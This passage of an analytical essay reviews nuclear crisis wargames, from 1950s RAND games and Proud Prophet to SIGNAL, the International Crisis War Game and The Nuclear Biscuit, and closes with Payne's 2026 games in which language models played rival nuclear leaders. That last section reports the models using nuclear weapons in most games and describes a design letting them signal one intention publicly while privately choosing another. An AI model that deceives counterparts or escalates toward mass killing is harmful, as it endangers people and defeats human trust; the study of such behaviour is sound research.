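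The two games ended differently. In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an artificial Middle East, then occupied both. The final round ended in atomic war after about two simulated years. The social scientists played their version four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon.

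Emery credits this restraint to realism. Three senior American diplomats and a group of RAND specialists worked on the fourth round almost full time for a month. The Soviet team modernised its forces while avoiding openly aggressive moves, which divided NATO. NATO members resisted heavy military spending until they were sure the weapons and tactics made sense, and they became more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. Emery thinks these players felt the weight of their decisions, whereas the mathematicians' abstract game let people launch casually. Emery grants that the reason is uncertain, since the mathematicians' players may not have taken the game seriously or may have been testing its limits.

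The mathematicians' rules suggest a simpler explanation. In a table that Emery reproduces, a hydrogen-bomb attack destroyed 50 percent of the target's capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its forces if nobody had yet hit the attacker that year and the target had not been attacked the year before. Otherwise the losses fell to 30, 15 and 15 percent. A country that struck first could therefore kill twice as large a share of its victim's population as the victim could in reply. A heavier level of losses applied in all cases, but the table does not explain when a player could inflict it, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Emery argues that self-interest alone should have restrained the players of both games, but this rule gave self-interested players a reason to strike early.

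The players' instructions also differed. In the social scientists' game, every team except the American one had to act as it thought its government would really behave. If specialists on Soviet politics believed that Moscow would avoid nuclear war, some of the restraint in the game came from that belief. The game also had only four rounds, and the first two served mainly to test the design. Realism may well have made these players careful, but the two games differ in nearly everything, so comparing them can't show that it did.

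### Restraint among senior players

The social scientists' model spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and to government, giving researchers many more games to study. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used the records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972 whose players included senior officials, officers and civilian strategists. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of these games. According to Emery, they did so when American troops faced serious defeat, and they regretted it.

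Pauly also looked for the reasons players gave for holding back. According to *Article Review 120*, Ludvik's (2019) critical review of the study, players mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, doubts about the military usefulness of nuclear weapons in nine, damage to reputation in eight, ethics in three and the danger of setting a precedent in one. Ludvik finds about a quarter of the classifications debatable. In one game, for example, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons and also feared escalation, but Pauly counted only the fear.

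It is also hard to know how much restraint 24 games without nuclear use show. Ludvik points out that Pauly describes one scenario only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO stayed out, nobody would expect the players to use nuclear weapons. Another game, DETEX, is better evidence of restraint because its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk, yet the American players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

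Ludvik takes the near absence of moral argument as evidence against the idea that a moral taboo restrained policymakers. Emery thinks that players had moral reasons but that the language of their profession didn't allow for them. The records are consistent with both views, so they can't settle the question.

Senior players were more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. This bears on the premise that people's play is close enough to how they would really act. It is also another possible reason the two RAND games differed, since only the social scientists' game is known to have included serving diplomats. The Pentagon aide John McNaughton had been involved in the economist Thomas Schelling's games a few months before the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the crisis, he remarked that it showed how realistic the games were.

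There is good evidence that players became absorbed. In one survey of players of games at MIT, 50 of 77 (64.9 percent) reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. Lincoln Bloomfield, who directed many of the games, compared leaving one to waking from a vivid dream and said the emotion took time to wear off.

There is less evidence that players changed their minds. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that players who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to decide, and that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. At MIT, a graduate student and staunch Democrat who had played the United States burst out in the debriefing, "For the first time in my life I sympathize with John Foster Dulles", the Republican secretary of state. This was a welcome change of view, because the student had come to understand an opponent's difficulties. But Davison ran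 such games himself, and a remark in a debriefing doesn't show how long the sympathy lasted.

### Proud Prophet, move by move

Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in simulated nuclear war, had two of the country's most senior defence officials make the decisions. Schelling had proposed a game to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis. The after-action report remains heavily redacted, so *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an essay in the US Army War College's *War Room*, relies mainly on Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Phillip Karber, who helped to create it, and the journalist William Langewiesche for its account.

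Play began on 13 June and ran around the clock for 12 days, with several hundred participants. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final decisions for the American side through stand-ins. Weinberger feared that players would behave differently if they knew the two men were involved, or that the news would leak to Moscow. Schelling directed the control team.

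The Soviet team opened with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO took four days to identify its source. Warsaw Pact forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind, and the front stabilised. Both sides nevertheless went on to use larger nuclear weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Western and Central Europe. They then used strategic weapons against military targets such as a Soviet naval base on the Baltic, and these strikes also damaged cities. Weinberger then ordered the last stage of NATO doctrine, massive strikes on Soviet forces and urban-industrial areas.

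According to Bracken, half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges, and at least as many would have died later from radiation and starvation. Rautenbach quotes the game's last message as "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here."

People chose each step in this war deliberately, and no machine malfunctioned. The Americans expected limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviet side stop and accept a ceasefire. The Soviet team took the strikes as a reason to hit back harder, which escalated the war in a way the Americans had not intended. The two sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other.

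Americans played the Soviet team and followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The game could therefore show only that Weinberger's assumptions conflicted with what his own government's specialists thought the Soviet Union would do. It was still well worth his time to learn this. War Room concludes that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, which may be true, but the game could not establish it.

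### Whether Proud Prophet changed American policy

Rautenbach writes that Proud Prophet contributed to a shift in American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Bracken says that Weinberger and Vessey immediately threw out many strategic concepts that they found irresponsible or beyond American capabilities. These included early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's have landed. Bracken also believes that the game moderated the Reagan administration's rhetoric about nuclear war.

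The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, accepts that the game gave people at high levels a sharper sense of the danger, but is more cautious about the game's wider effect. Most of the official report is still secret, and nobody has established whether or when Weinberger briefed President Reagan on the game.

Even a firm decision by Weinberger might not have changed the war plans. Earlier presidential directives had called for an option to spare certain targets, such as capital cities, and for a choice about whether to launch while under attack. According to the archive, by early 1982 military planners had in practice removed the option to spare those targets and made launching under attack virtually automatic. Historians therefore need to check the plans themselves when a defence secretary says he has thrown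 out a concept.

NATO was still rehearsing early nuclear use in November 1983, five months after Proud Prophet. Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013) describes an exercise that month in which the alliance practised a gradual shift from conventional to nuclear war. NATO first requested limited nuclear use, then carried out further simulated nuclear strikes on the morning of 11 November, when the exercise ended. This is weaker evidence against Bracken than it looks, because Weinberger couldn't rewrite an alliance's doctrine in five months and large exercises are planned long in advance. The Pentagon had started planning one for March 1982 about three years ahead.

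There were other reasons for American policy to soften. Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years and wanted to abolish them. In February 1982, officials prepared a briefing for him on American war plans, with an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence. Later, his administration learned that Soviet leaders had feared an American first strike during 1983. Jones, Blanton and Harper quote Reagan's reaction as "Really Scary" in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*. In 1985 and 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev was a willing negotiating partner.

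These causes could account for most of the change without Proud Prophet. Participants' testimony makes it likely that the game changed Weinberger's and Vessey's minds about some ideas, but there is no proof that it changed national policy. A memo from Weinberger citing the game, or a revision of the war plans soon after June 1983, would greatly strengthen Bracken's case.

Proud Prophet was unusual in having its most senior participants make decisions themselves. In the March 1982 exercise IVY LEAGUE, by contrast, former Secretary of State William Rogers played the president. Officials scheduled Reagan to watch part of the exercise and join a telephone call, and the Pentagon separately invited him to spend half an hour observing the decision to execute the war plan. Rogers therefore practiced the decisions that only Reagan could make in a real war.

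### One crisis played three times

More recent exercises add AI to the crisis, such as the Institute for Security and Technology's tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command. Rautenbach cites it as a sign that structured simulations can produce useful insights, without giving an example of one. A discussion among experts can uncover dangers that nobody had listed, but it can't measure how often they would occur.

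The European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European leaders, ran a workshop with a more experimental design. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups played the same crisis three times on a "digital twin", in this case a prototype computer simulation of nuclear decision-making. The players came from the network's younger generation and included former military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and policy professionals.

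| Round | What the groups faced | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplomatic options, intelligence updates and group discussion | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The same crisis with AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption | The groups had played the crisis once |
| 3 | The same disruptions, with AI-based warnings about bias | The groups had played it twice and knew the disruptions |

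The warnings appeared before a group began its discussion. They marked points where bias might arise but did not recommend any action. Afterwards, the groups compared their three outcomes and said where they thought bias had arisen and whether the warnings had helped.

Pogrebna and Paul do not say how many people or groups took part, and they give no results by round, so readers can't tell whether any group escalated more when the deepfakes arrived or less once it had the warnings. The organisers held the workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which protects speakers' identities but would still have allowed totals to be published.

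Even with totals, it would be hard to tell how much the warnings helped, because groups may also improve with practice. Suppose seven of ten groups ended in nuclear war in the second round and four in the third. If ten other groups played the crisis three times with no added technology, and their wars fell from five to three between the same rounds, practice alone might explain two of the three wars avoided. The remaining difference of one could easily be chance. The best comparison would be with groups that faced the disruptions again in the third round but got no warnings. Experimental wargames such as the International Crisis War Game make this kind of comparison between groups.

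Such comparisons need many groups, and software can make them cheaper to run. WESUE, an EU-funded project on unintended escalation, started with a few paper wargames about crises in Europe and later developed digital versions, according to CORDIS's *Could war-gaming help turn back the hands of the doomsday clock?* (2026). Jean-François Bélanger, who coordinated the project, turned to games because governments make most decisions in such crises in private and leave little data.

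### Trusting the AI when it agrees

According to reflections from the European workshop, participants tended to assume before playing that an adversary's conciliatory signals would be deceptive, and to see their own side's nuclear posture as defensive. As the simulated crisis unfolded, they often explained mobilisation as a way to keep the peace, while recognising that the same move by an opponent would look aggressive. Proud Prophet had gone wrong in much the same way. The workshop's participants also noticed that people who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise gained authority.

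The simulation included an AI tool that presented warnings and predictions, often with graphs and confidence intervals. One participant said that "the AI gave us confidence", while another complained that "we didn't know what it was optimising for". Participants reported that groups took the tool's output as confirmation when it matched their expectations and tended to set it aside when it contradicted them. Few groups could point to a moment when someone would stop to ask what the model assumed or how anyone would notice an error in it.

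Pogrebna and Paul overstate the evidence when they say in their summary that the workshop showed trust in AI to be highly selective. Many of the reflections concern how real leaders might behave, and the organisers had invited participants to look for bias, which makes people more likely to report it. People are also bad at recognising their own biases, since someone who dismisses good advice usually believes there was a reason. The three rounds couldn't test the claim either, because they varied the deception and the warnings but didn't compare groups with and without an AI adviser.

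Selective trust can also be sensible. Suppose that a player and an AI each judge correctly 80 percent of the time whether an alarm is real, and that their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 94 percent of the time, so the player should become more confident. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a player who remains 80 percent sure is making a mistake, and so is one who simply defers to the AI. The right response is to look for more evidence, if there is time. Agreement is weaker evidence if the AI learned from assumptions the player shares, because they will then tend to make the same errors.

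It is unclear how well the workshop's participants reasoned. To find out, researchers would have to record each player's judgment before they saw the AI's advice, and know whether the judgment or the advice was right, as researchers do in experiments on automation bias.

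## What players' choices reveal about nuclear decisions

In the European workshop, practice could explain any improvement between rounds. Researchers avoid this problem by giving different players different versions of a game. Two large studies, SIGNAL and the International Crisis War Game, did this for nuclear crises. A virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit has one player at a time act as president. The designers of these games wanted to learn how people decide, which works only if players' choices match closely enough what they would do in a real crisis.

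### How a game isolates a cause

Researchers can use a game to study whether a new weapon makes nuclear war more likely. They give every team the same scenario, map, briefing and time limit, randomly choose which teams also receive the weapon, and count how many teams in each group use nuclear weapons. If players could choose for themselves, the more aggressive ones might take the weapon, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the weapon or the players had caused any difference between the groups.

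A difference between groups can still be due to chance. If 30 of 100 teams with the weapon escalate to nuclear use and 20 of 100 without it do, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if the weapon had no effect. With 1,000 teams in each group and the same percentages, chance would be very unlikely to produce that gap. Nobody could have repeated an exercise as large as Proud Prophet that often.

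*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) adds that researchers should record play automatically where they can, and should offer players some actions that fit the hypothesis and some that don't. SIGNAL also uses fixed rules instead of referees to avoid inconsistent rulings.

A comparison between groups can be informative even if some of the play is unrealistic. If players launch too readily because nobody really dies, the share who launch will be a poor guide to what leaders would do. The difference between the groups may still be about right if the lack of real deaths affects both equally, but it probably affects them unequally when the comparison involves a weapon whose main attraction is that it kills fewer people.

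### SIGNAL and small nuclear weapons

In SIGNAL, three players lead the fictional states of Orange, Green and Purple on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons but Orange does not, so it gets extra resources and a bonus point.

Each of the five rounds begins with public signals. Players put up to 12 tokens on places where they might act, and lay up to eight cards face down. The back of a card shows opponents whether it is a nuclear attack, a conventional military action or a building project, but not which one or where it will happen. Players pay for each card they lay, even if it is a threat they never carry out. They can also bargain, threaten and form alliances by talking or in a chat window. They then take turns to match a card with a token, or pass.

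If Green lays a nuclear card and puts a token on Purple's oil field, Purple might offer a trade, lay a nuclear card of its own or treat the threat as a bluff. The designers meant most conflicts to start over small neutral states with valuable resources, and this seems to have worked. These states covered about 17 percent of the map, but players placed 39 percent of the tokens there.

The researchers varied the nuclear arsenal between games. In the control games, Green and Purple had only traditional nuclear weapons, which destroy several hexagons for the rest of the game. In other games they also had two "tailored" weapons: a precise low-yield weapon that destroys a single hexagon, and an electromagnetic pulse that disables infrastructure for one round. Some strategists believe that tailored weapons make threats more credible and so prevent war, while others fear that they make nuclear use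 more tempting.

The first round of data collection ended in December 2019 and produced 479 usable games, 447 of them online. Letchford and colleagues report that players made significant use of the cards for traditional nuclear weapons and conventional attacks, but little use of the cards for the two tailored weapons. They do not report whether players with tailored weapons used nuclear weapons more often.

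Small nuclear weapons may make a difference even if players rarely used them overall. The control games didn't include the tailored cards, so the cards' total use across all games would be fairly low even if players who had them liked them. The new weapons could also change how people use the old ones, for example if a small strike makes a large reply more likely. Comparing the share of games with any nuclear attack, with and without the tailored weapons, is a better test of their effect.

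Low-yield nuclear weapons may tempt real leaders more than they tempt players of SIGNAL. A president might prefer such a weapon because it would kill fewer civilians and provoke less outrage, but a player has little reason to care about either. Players give up about as much to use a nuclear weapon as to use other military force, and the game has no penalty for breaking a taboo. The researchers chose this design because a built-in penalty would have biased players against the behaviour being studied.

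### An attack on nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the International Crisis War Game with 580 players in 115 teams. Sessions took place at the Naval War College, at universities and other places in several countries, and online. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power in a dispute with its equally strong neighbour, "Other State".

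In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. After each scenario, the team chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan, and its members answered a survey.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. The first group had an exploit, a cyber weapon that could cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. The second had a vulnerability, so Other State could do the same to them. The third had both, and the fourth had neither. If fear of losing one's weapons leads to a first strike, the teams with only a vulnerability should have been the most likely to launch one.

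| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent of all teams did, and all of them had the exploit. If the groups were about equal in size, the figures of 21 and 11 percent represent roughly six teams and three, so the difference between those two groups could easily be chance. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the gap between teams with and without the exploit, because if the exploit made no difference, the probability that all nine or so teams that used nuclear weapons had it would be less than 1 in 500.

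Schneider and colleagues conclude that a vulnerability encourages restraint. In the surveys, 60 percent of players with only a vulnerability said so in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second. Teams with neither feature didn't use nuclear weapons either, so the data on nuclear use can't confirm this effect. There is good evidence that vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first, but it is less certain that the vulnerability made them more cautious.

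The exploit was also associated with counterforce, or attacks intended to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 43 teams described such a campaign in their written plans. Twenty relied on the cyber attack, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four planned attacks without it. This overlap does not prove that the exploit led to the air strikes, because a team determined to disarm its enemy would use every tool available. The random assignment is better evidence, and Schneider and colleagues report that teams with only the exploit were more likely to choose air or naval counterforce strikes.

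The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, which is partly unfair to the players. The researchers told them in the briefing that the exploit had "a high probability of success", so teams that relied on it were believing what they had been told. The researchers made the exploit unrealistically powerful so that, if it had no effect, they could rule out a weak weapon as the reason. The teams without the exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of them still included a cyber attack on the enemy's nuclear command in their plans.

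### Taking people out of the loop

Some teams with a vulnerability planned to protect their deterrent in another way, by letting lower-ranking commanders launch without further permission (predelegation) or by automating retaliation. One team wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Schneider and colleagues document this mainly with quotations from plans and surveys, so it is hard to say how common it was.

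These players wanted their weapons to work without human control because they feared that the enemy would cut the connection between the leaders and the weapons. Their reason had little to do with trusting a machine's judgment. A campaign to persuade people that AI makes mistakes might not change such a plan, because the team could accept the risk of mistakes to keep its threat credible. Schneider and colleagues recommend a more resilient communications network, which would address the reason for the plan.

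The game has no live opponent, but the teams' written plans suggest what could happen if two teams met. In the first scenario, one team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State launched a nuclear attack or successfully attacked the command network. In the same scenario, 45 percent of the teams with only an exploit attacked the other side's command network. Many players considered such an attack less escalatory than the alternatives because it was covert. If one of these teams had faced the team that had given these orders, a network attack meant to avoid nuclear war could have started one without anyone intending it or either cabinet making a final decision to launch.

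The team that predelegated planned to tell Other State about its orders, which might have prevented this. But a warning works only if the other side believes it, and the hotline in Proud Prophet failed because the other side did not believe the messages. Researchers could test the danger with little effort by pairing all the plans they already have and counting how many pairs end in a nuclear launch that neither team wanted.

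### A president with 15 minutes

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) created The Nuclear Biscuit, in which the player wears a headset and plays the US president. In *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, D'Agostino (2022) describes how an alarm sounds, an officer leads the president to a secure room and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes.

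ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021), a repost of a Guardian report, describes the simulation's scenario. Sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic, and the military aide who carries the launch plans has been trained to say nothing. The player can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. If the president waits too long, the incoming missiles may destroy America's land-based missiles before they can be launched. The simulation ends when the aide displays the launch codes, and the player doesn't learn what happens next.

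Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals in late 2021. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of an interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even when they had heard that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false. In 2021, while the work was still going on, Kütt gave the Guardian a starker account, saying that very few people had decided not to respond. The later figure is the better one to use, and it implies that about a third of participants did not launch.

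Weiner said that players wished they knew more or found something unclear, but felt pressure to decide anyway. Their questions could show whether they doubted the warning. A player who asks whether radar has confirmed the launch is checking the warning system, while one who asks which strike kills the fewest people has already accepted that the attack is real. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) archived transcripts of the play and of the interviews afterwards. These were due for release in December 2025, so other researchers can now count such questions.

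Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security expected results in 2024, but no full analysis appears to have been published in a journal as of late 2026. In an abstract for a 2024 seminar, the program describes one experiment and two controlled observations, and concludes that the results cast doubt on whether presidents would decide rationally. The abstract doesn't name the feature that varied in the experiment, so the two-thirds figure is a rate of launching in one scenario and can't show which part of the scenario made people launch.

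Players could reasonably believe the warning, so their choices don't show that they ignored good reasons to doubt it. Petrov distrusted his warning partly because five missiles made no sense as a first strike. The 299 missiles in the players' warning were much closer to what he expected from a real attack. Retaliating could still have been a bad decision, because it would kill millions of Russians without saving the Americans whom the first missiles were about to kill.

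### The missing choice

Kütt's remarks to the Guardian suggest that the three choices on the table were all strikes, and that players who wanted to do nothing had to think of that option themselves. Weiner later ran a survey experiment to test the effect of this. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when the list of options included "don't launch". Many of those who switched had otherwise picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* likewise reports that without the explicit choice, most people selected some form of retaliation, even when they felt deeply uneasy about it.

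Some of the players counted in the two-thirds figure probably wanted to kill as few people as possible and took the smallest strike because they weren't offered the option of not launching. It would be wrong to call them eager to retaliate. But if a real president's advisers would also present only strikes, leaving out that option makes the simulation more realistic. Either way, it follows that advisers should present not launching as prominently as any strike, as Weiner recommends.

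Global Zero, which campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons and supported the project, also wanted the simulation to make people grapple with the consequences of American nuclear strategy, and used it to argue against launching on warning. Including a missing adviser and a decision deadline makes sense for advocacy, but a researcher would have reason to vary both, because a president whose adviser arrived on time might choose differently.

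### What each game gives up

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a "trilemma" between contextual realism, player engagement and analytical utility, which is how well a game answers the research question. Designers who increase one usually get less of another.

Realistic detail in a game makes it harder to tell what caused a player's choices. Players testing an early map for SIGNAL treated a large country at the top as Russia and the area to its west as Europe, although neither was labelled. They may have been acting on their views of Russia instead of reacting to the weapons in the game. The designers changed the countries' shapes and avoided making any of them red, which made the results easier to interpret but gave players less reason to think about real states.

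Realism can also make a game boring. A game that made players choose rations and uniforms for thousands of troops would be more realistic, but almost nobody would finish it. A very simple game makes it easy to measure one decision, but players who don't care about the outcome may choose carelessly. Extra options make play more interesting but divide players' choices among more alternatives, so researchers need more games to detect an effect.

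| Game | Main strength | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNAL | Live opponents and hundreds of games under the same rules | Real countries, realistic timing and any built-in horror of nuclear use |
| International Crisis War Game | A clean comparison between four randomly assigned groups | An opponent who reacts, and consequences for the team's choices |
| The Nuclear Biscuit | A vivid minute-by-minute experience of one decision | Teamwork, earlier diplomacy and anything after the launch order |

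Reddie and colleagues place the International Crisis War Game close to pure analytical utility because nothing a team does in the first scenario changes the second. Schneider and colleagues worried that this separation would lead to rash one-off moves. They were reassured when many teams wrote conditional plans, such as "if Other State does this, we will do that", and others saved their exploit for later. These players were thinking ahead, but they could only guess how Other State would respond.

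Using several methods is probably better than looking for a perfect compromise. If people behave similarly in a realistic game with few players and an abstract one with many, the result is less likely to come from one game's rules. The finding about unlisted choices already has fairly strong support of this kind, because Weiner found it with a list of strikes, and the survey by Slovic and colleagues showed that adding a larger strike made a smaller one more popular.

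### Imaginary deaths and imaginary defeats

Nobody dies in a game, which may make players more willing to launch. SIGNAL provides some evidence of this. Letchford and colleagues saw players provoke others for fun or use nuclear weapons at random. They also recruited some players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and someone who wants to finish and get paid has little reason to care about the cities in the game.

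In the International Crisis War Game, most teams avoided nuclear weapons even after an invasion. One explanation for holding back was that using them was "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Another player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of the government for wanting to use them. Players also understood the scenario. When Schneider and colleagues tested comprehension, 97.5 percent of players in an online version answered correctly, compared with 73 percent of people who received the same material as a survey.

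But if players launch more readily because the deaths are imaginary, they also hold back more readily because defeat is imaginary. A cabinet that holds back in the game goes home after three hours, while a real leader whose army was collapsing could lose the country by making the same decision. The low rate of nuclear use in the game could therefore be lower than the rate among real leaders in that position, and nobody knows which of the two distortions is larger. Researchers could learn something about the effect of imaginary defeat by paying half of the teams according to how much territory they kept.

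The same problem applies to Emery's restrained diplomats at RAND, who took their game seriously but did not have their own families in danger.

### Playing to win

People who play games often want to win them, whereas a head of government mainly wants to avoid disaster. This objection applies especially to SIGNAL, because players score points relative to each other, so one player's gain is always someone else's loss. Players also know that the fifth round is the last, and an attack at the end of that round brings no retaliation. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that the known ending probably affects behaviour. Other researchers could estimate how much by checking whether nuclear attacks cluster in the final round.

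Some SIGNAL players ignored the score. A few tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the rules made impossible. They evidently valued peace more than winning, and their behaviour might be closer to good statesmanship than the behaviour the designers' scoring rewarded.

The objection applies much less to the International Crisis War Game, which has no score and no winner. Almost a quarter of the teams used the phrase "status quo" in their first plans, and only three suggested using the crisis to change the status quo in their favour. The teams still became more aggressive when they had the exploit, and the desire to win a game can't easily explain that. The Nuclear Biscuit has no winner either. Its players may have felt pressure to act because a clock was running, but a president would feel that pressure too.

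### Citizens, experts and teams

The few people who make nuclear decisions have had unusual careers, and most players have little in common with them. Surveys find substantial public support for nuclear use. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, described in Scientific American, around 56 percent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 American troops. Around 48 percent approved of a strike that would kill two million.

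The more recent survey that Slovic and Lin used shows how easily such answers change. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, recruited nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats and randomly varied how many troops would die in the war. Support for a strike rose with the number of troops it would save. People were also less willing to save 8,000 troops when this reduced deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it reduced them from 8,000 to zero.

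Comparing these percentages with the 9 percent of teams that used nuclear weapons in the International Crisis War Game, or with the two games in 26 in Pauly's records, is unfair to the public and does not show that elites are far more careful. Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons in the survey, while Other State could in the war game. Slovic and colleagues also gave people two options at first and three later, whereas the teams had sixteen.

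Teams can also hide individual aggression. If each person independently has a 25 percent chance of favouring a nuclear strike, and a cabinet of five decides by majority vote, only about 10 percent of cabinets would launch. Citizens in cabinets could then look like cautious elites, although no individual had changed their mind. A president with sole authority to launch is closer to one person in a survey than to a cabinet that votes, at least if the advisers are absent.

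A fair test would put experts and non-experts in the same game. The best evidence that they differ is still from the 1960s, when senior American players were more cautious than Stanford undergraduates. But Schneider and colleagues report that nuclear and cyber experts used the exploit, as did students and ordinary citizens. This suggests that expertise doesn't remove the temptation to use it, though the researchers left a detailed comparison by expertise for later work.

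Reddie and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the players of that game as elites with nuclear and cyber expertise. More than half called themselves senior professionals, but only 16 percent reported nuclear expertise and 15 percent cyber expertise. Comparing language models with these teams therefore means comparing them with a mixed group, not a sample of national leaders. The Nuclear Biscuit transcripts may offer a better comparison because students and policy professionals went through the same simulation.

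These studies support the second premise only in a limited form. Players probably react to some changes in a crisis in the same direction as leaders would, especially changes in what they believe they can get away with. But how often players use nuclear weapons overall is a poor predictor of how often anyone else would. A stronger test would be to disguise a historical crisis, check that players don't recognise it, and see whether they make the same choices as the real leaders.

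### Why good data can come with poor lessons

Researchers can learn a great deal from players' choices even if the players learn nothing. Weiner and Kütt found that two-thirds of people launch in The Nuclear Biscuit, which shows how people respond to that situation. Finding out whether the simulation taught players anything would take before-and-after tests and a comparison with people who had not played.

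Players learn the rules of the game. Letchford and colleagues gave people a practice round in SIGNAL because, without one, more of them made poor early choices that affected the rest of the game. Someone who plays better in round four than in round one has learned something about SIGNAL, but that may be a lesson about deterrence or only that conventional missiles are good value in the game.

Controls that make a game better for research can make it worse for teaching. Schneider and colleagues didn't let an opponent or referee respond to the teams' plans, so that every team would face the same second scenario. A team that risked its country's survival on a cyber attack therefore never found out whether the attack worked, and could leave more confident than it arrived. A teacher would want the attack to fail sometimes and would spend the debriefing on why the team had expected it to work.

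Richard Burt, a former American arms negotiator, said that one leaves The Nuclear Biscuit "a changed person", according to Princeton's programme. He didn't say what had changed, and shock can leave someone more frightened without helping them decide better. Far more people have watched an animated film based on the simulation than have played it. The film had over 6.5 million views within six months of its release in 2023, so it would be worth finding out whether viewers learn less than players do.

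Weiner's work on the missing choice suggests a good way to measure this. Researchers could randomly assign some people to play the simulation, others to watch the film, and a third group to do neither. A month later, everyone would face a different nuclear crisis with a list of options containing only strikes. If the players had learned something useful, they would be more likely than the others to ask whether they had to launch.

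## Simulations in which AI models play the leaders

Many people first heard about AI and nuclear escalation in February 2026, through reports of games played only by AI models. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. News coverage focused on the models' use of nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Typical headlines were Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, quotes a New Scientist headline about AIs that "can't stop recommending nuclear strikes", although the models were playing leaders, not advising them.

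### How Payne's game worked

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, while Beta had a much larger army and a leader whom the briefing described as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic.

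Each turn had three steps:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and how far it could believe the opponent.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next move and gave its confidence.
3. **Decision.** It wrote a public signal of what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options based on the escalation ladder of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist. The game assigned a number to each option, but the models saw only the options' descriptions. Eight concessions ran from −95 for complete surrender to −5 for a symbolic gesture. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions counted as 0 and all-out conventional war as 100. Announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" counted as 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target as 450,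 a threat to destroy cities as 850, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population as 1,000.

The side with the higher number gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was larger. A big enough lead ended the game at once. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the time limit won.

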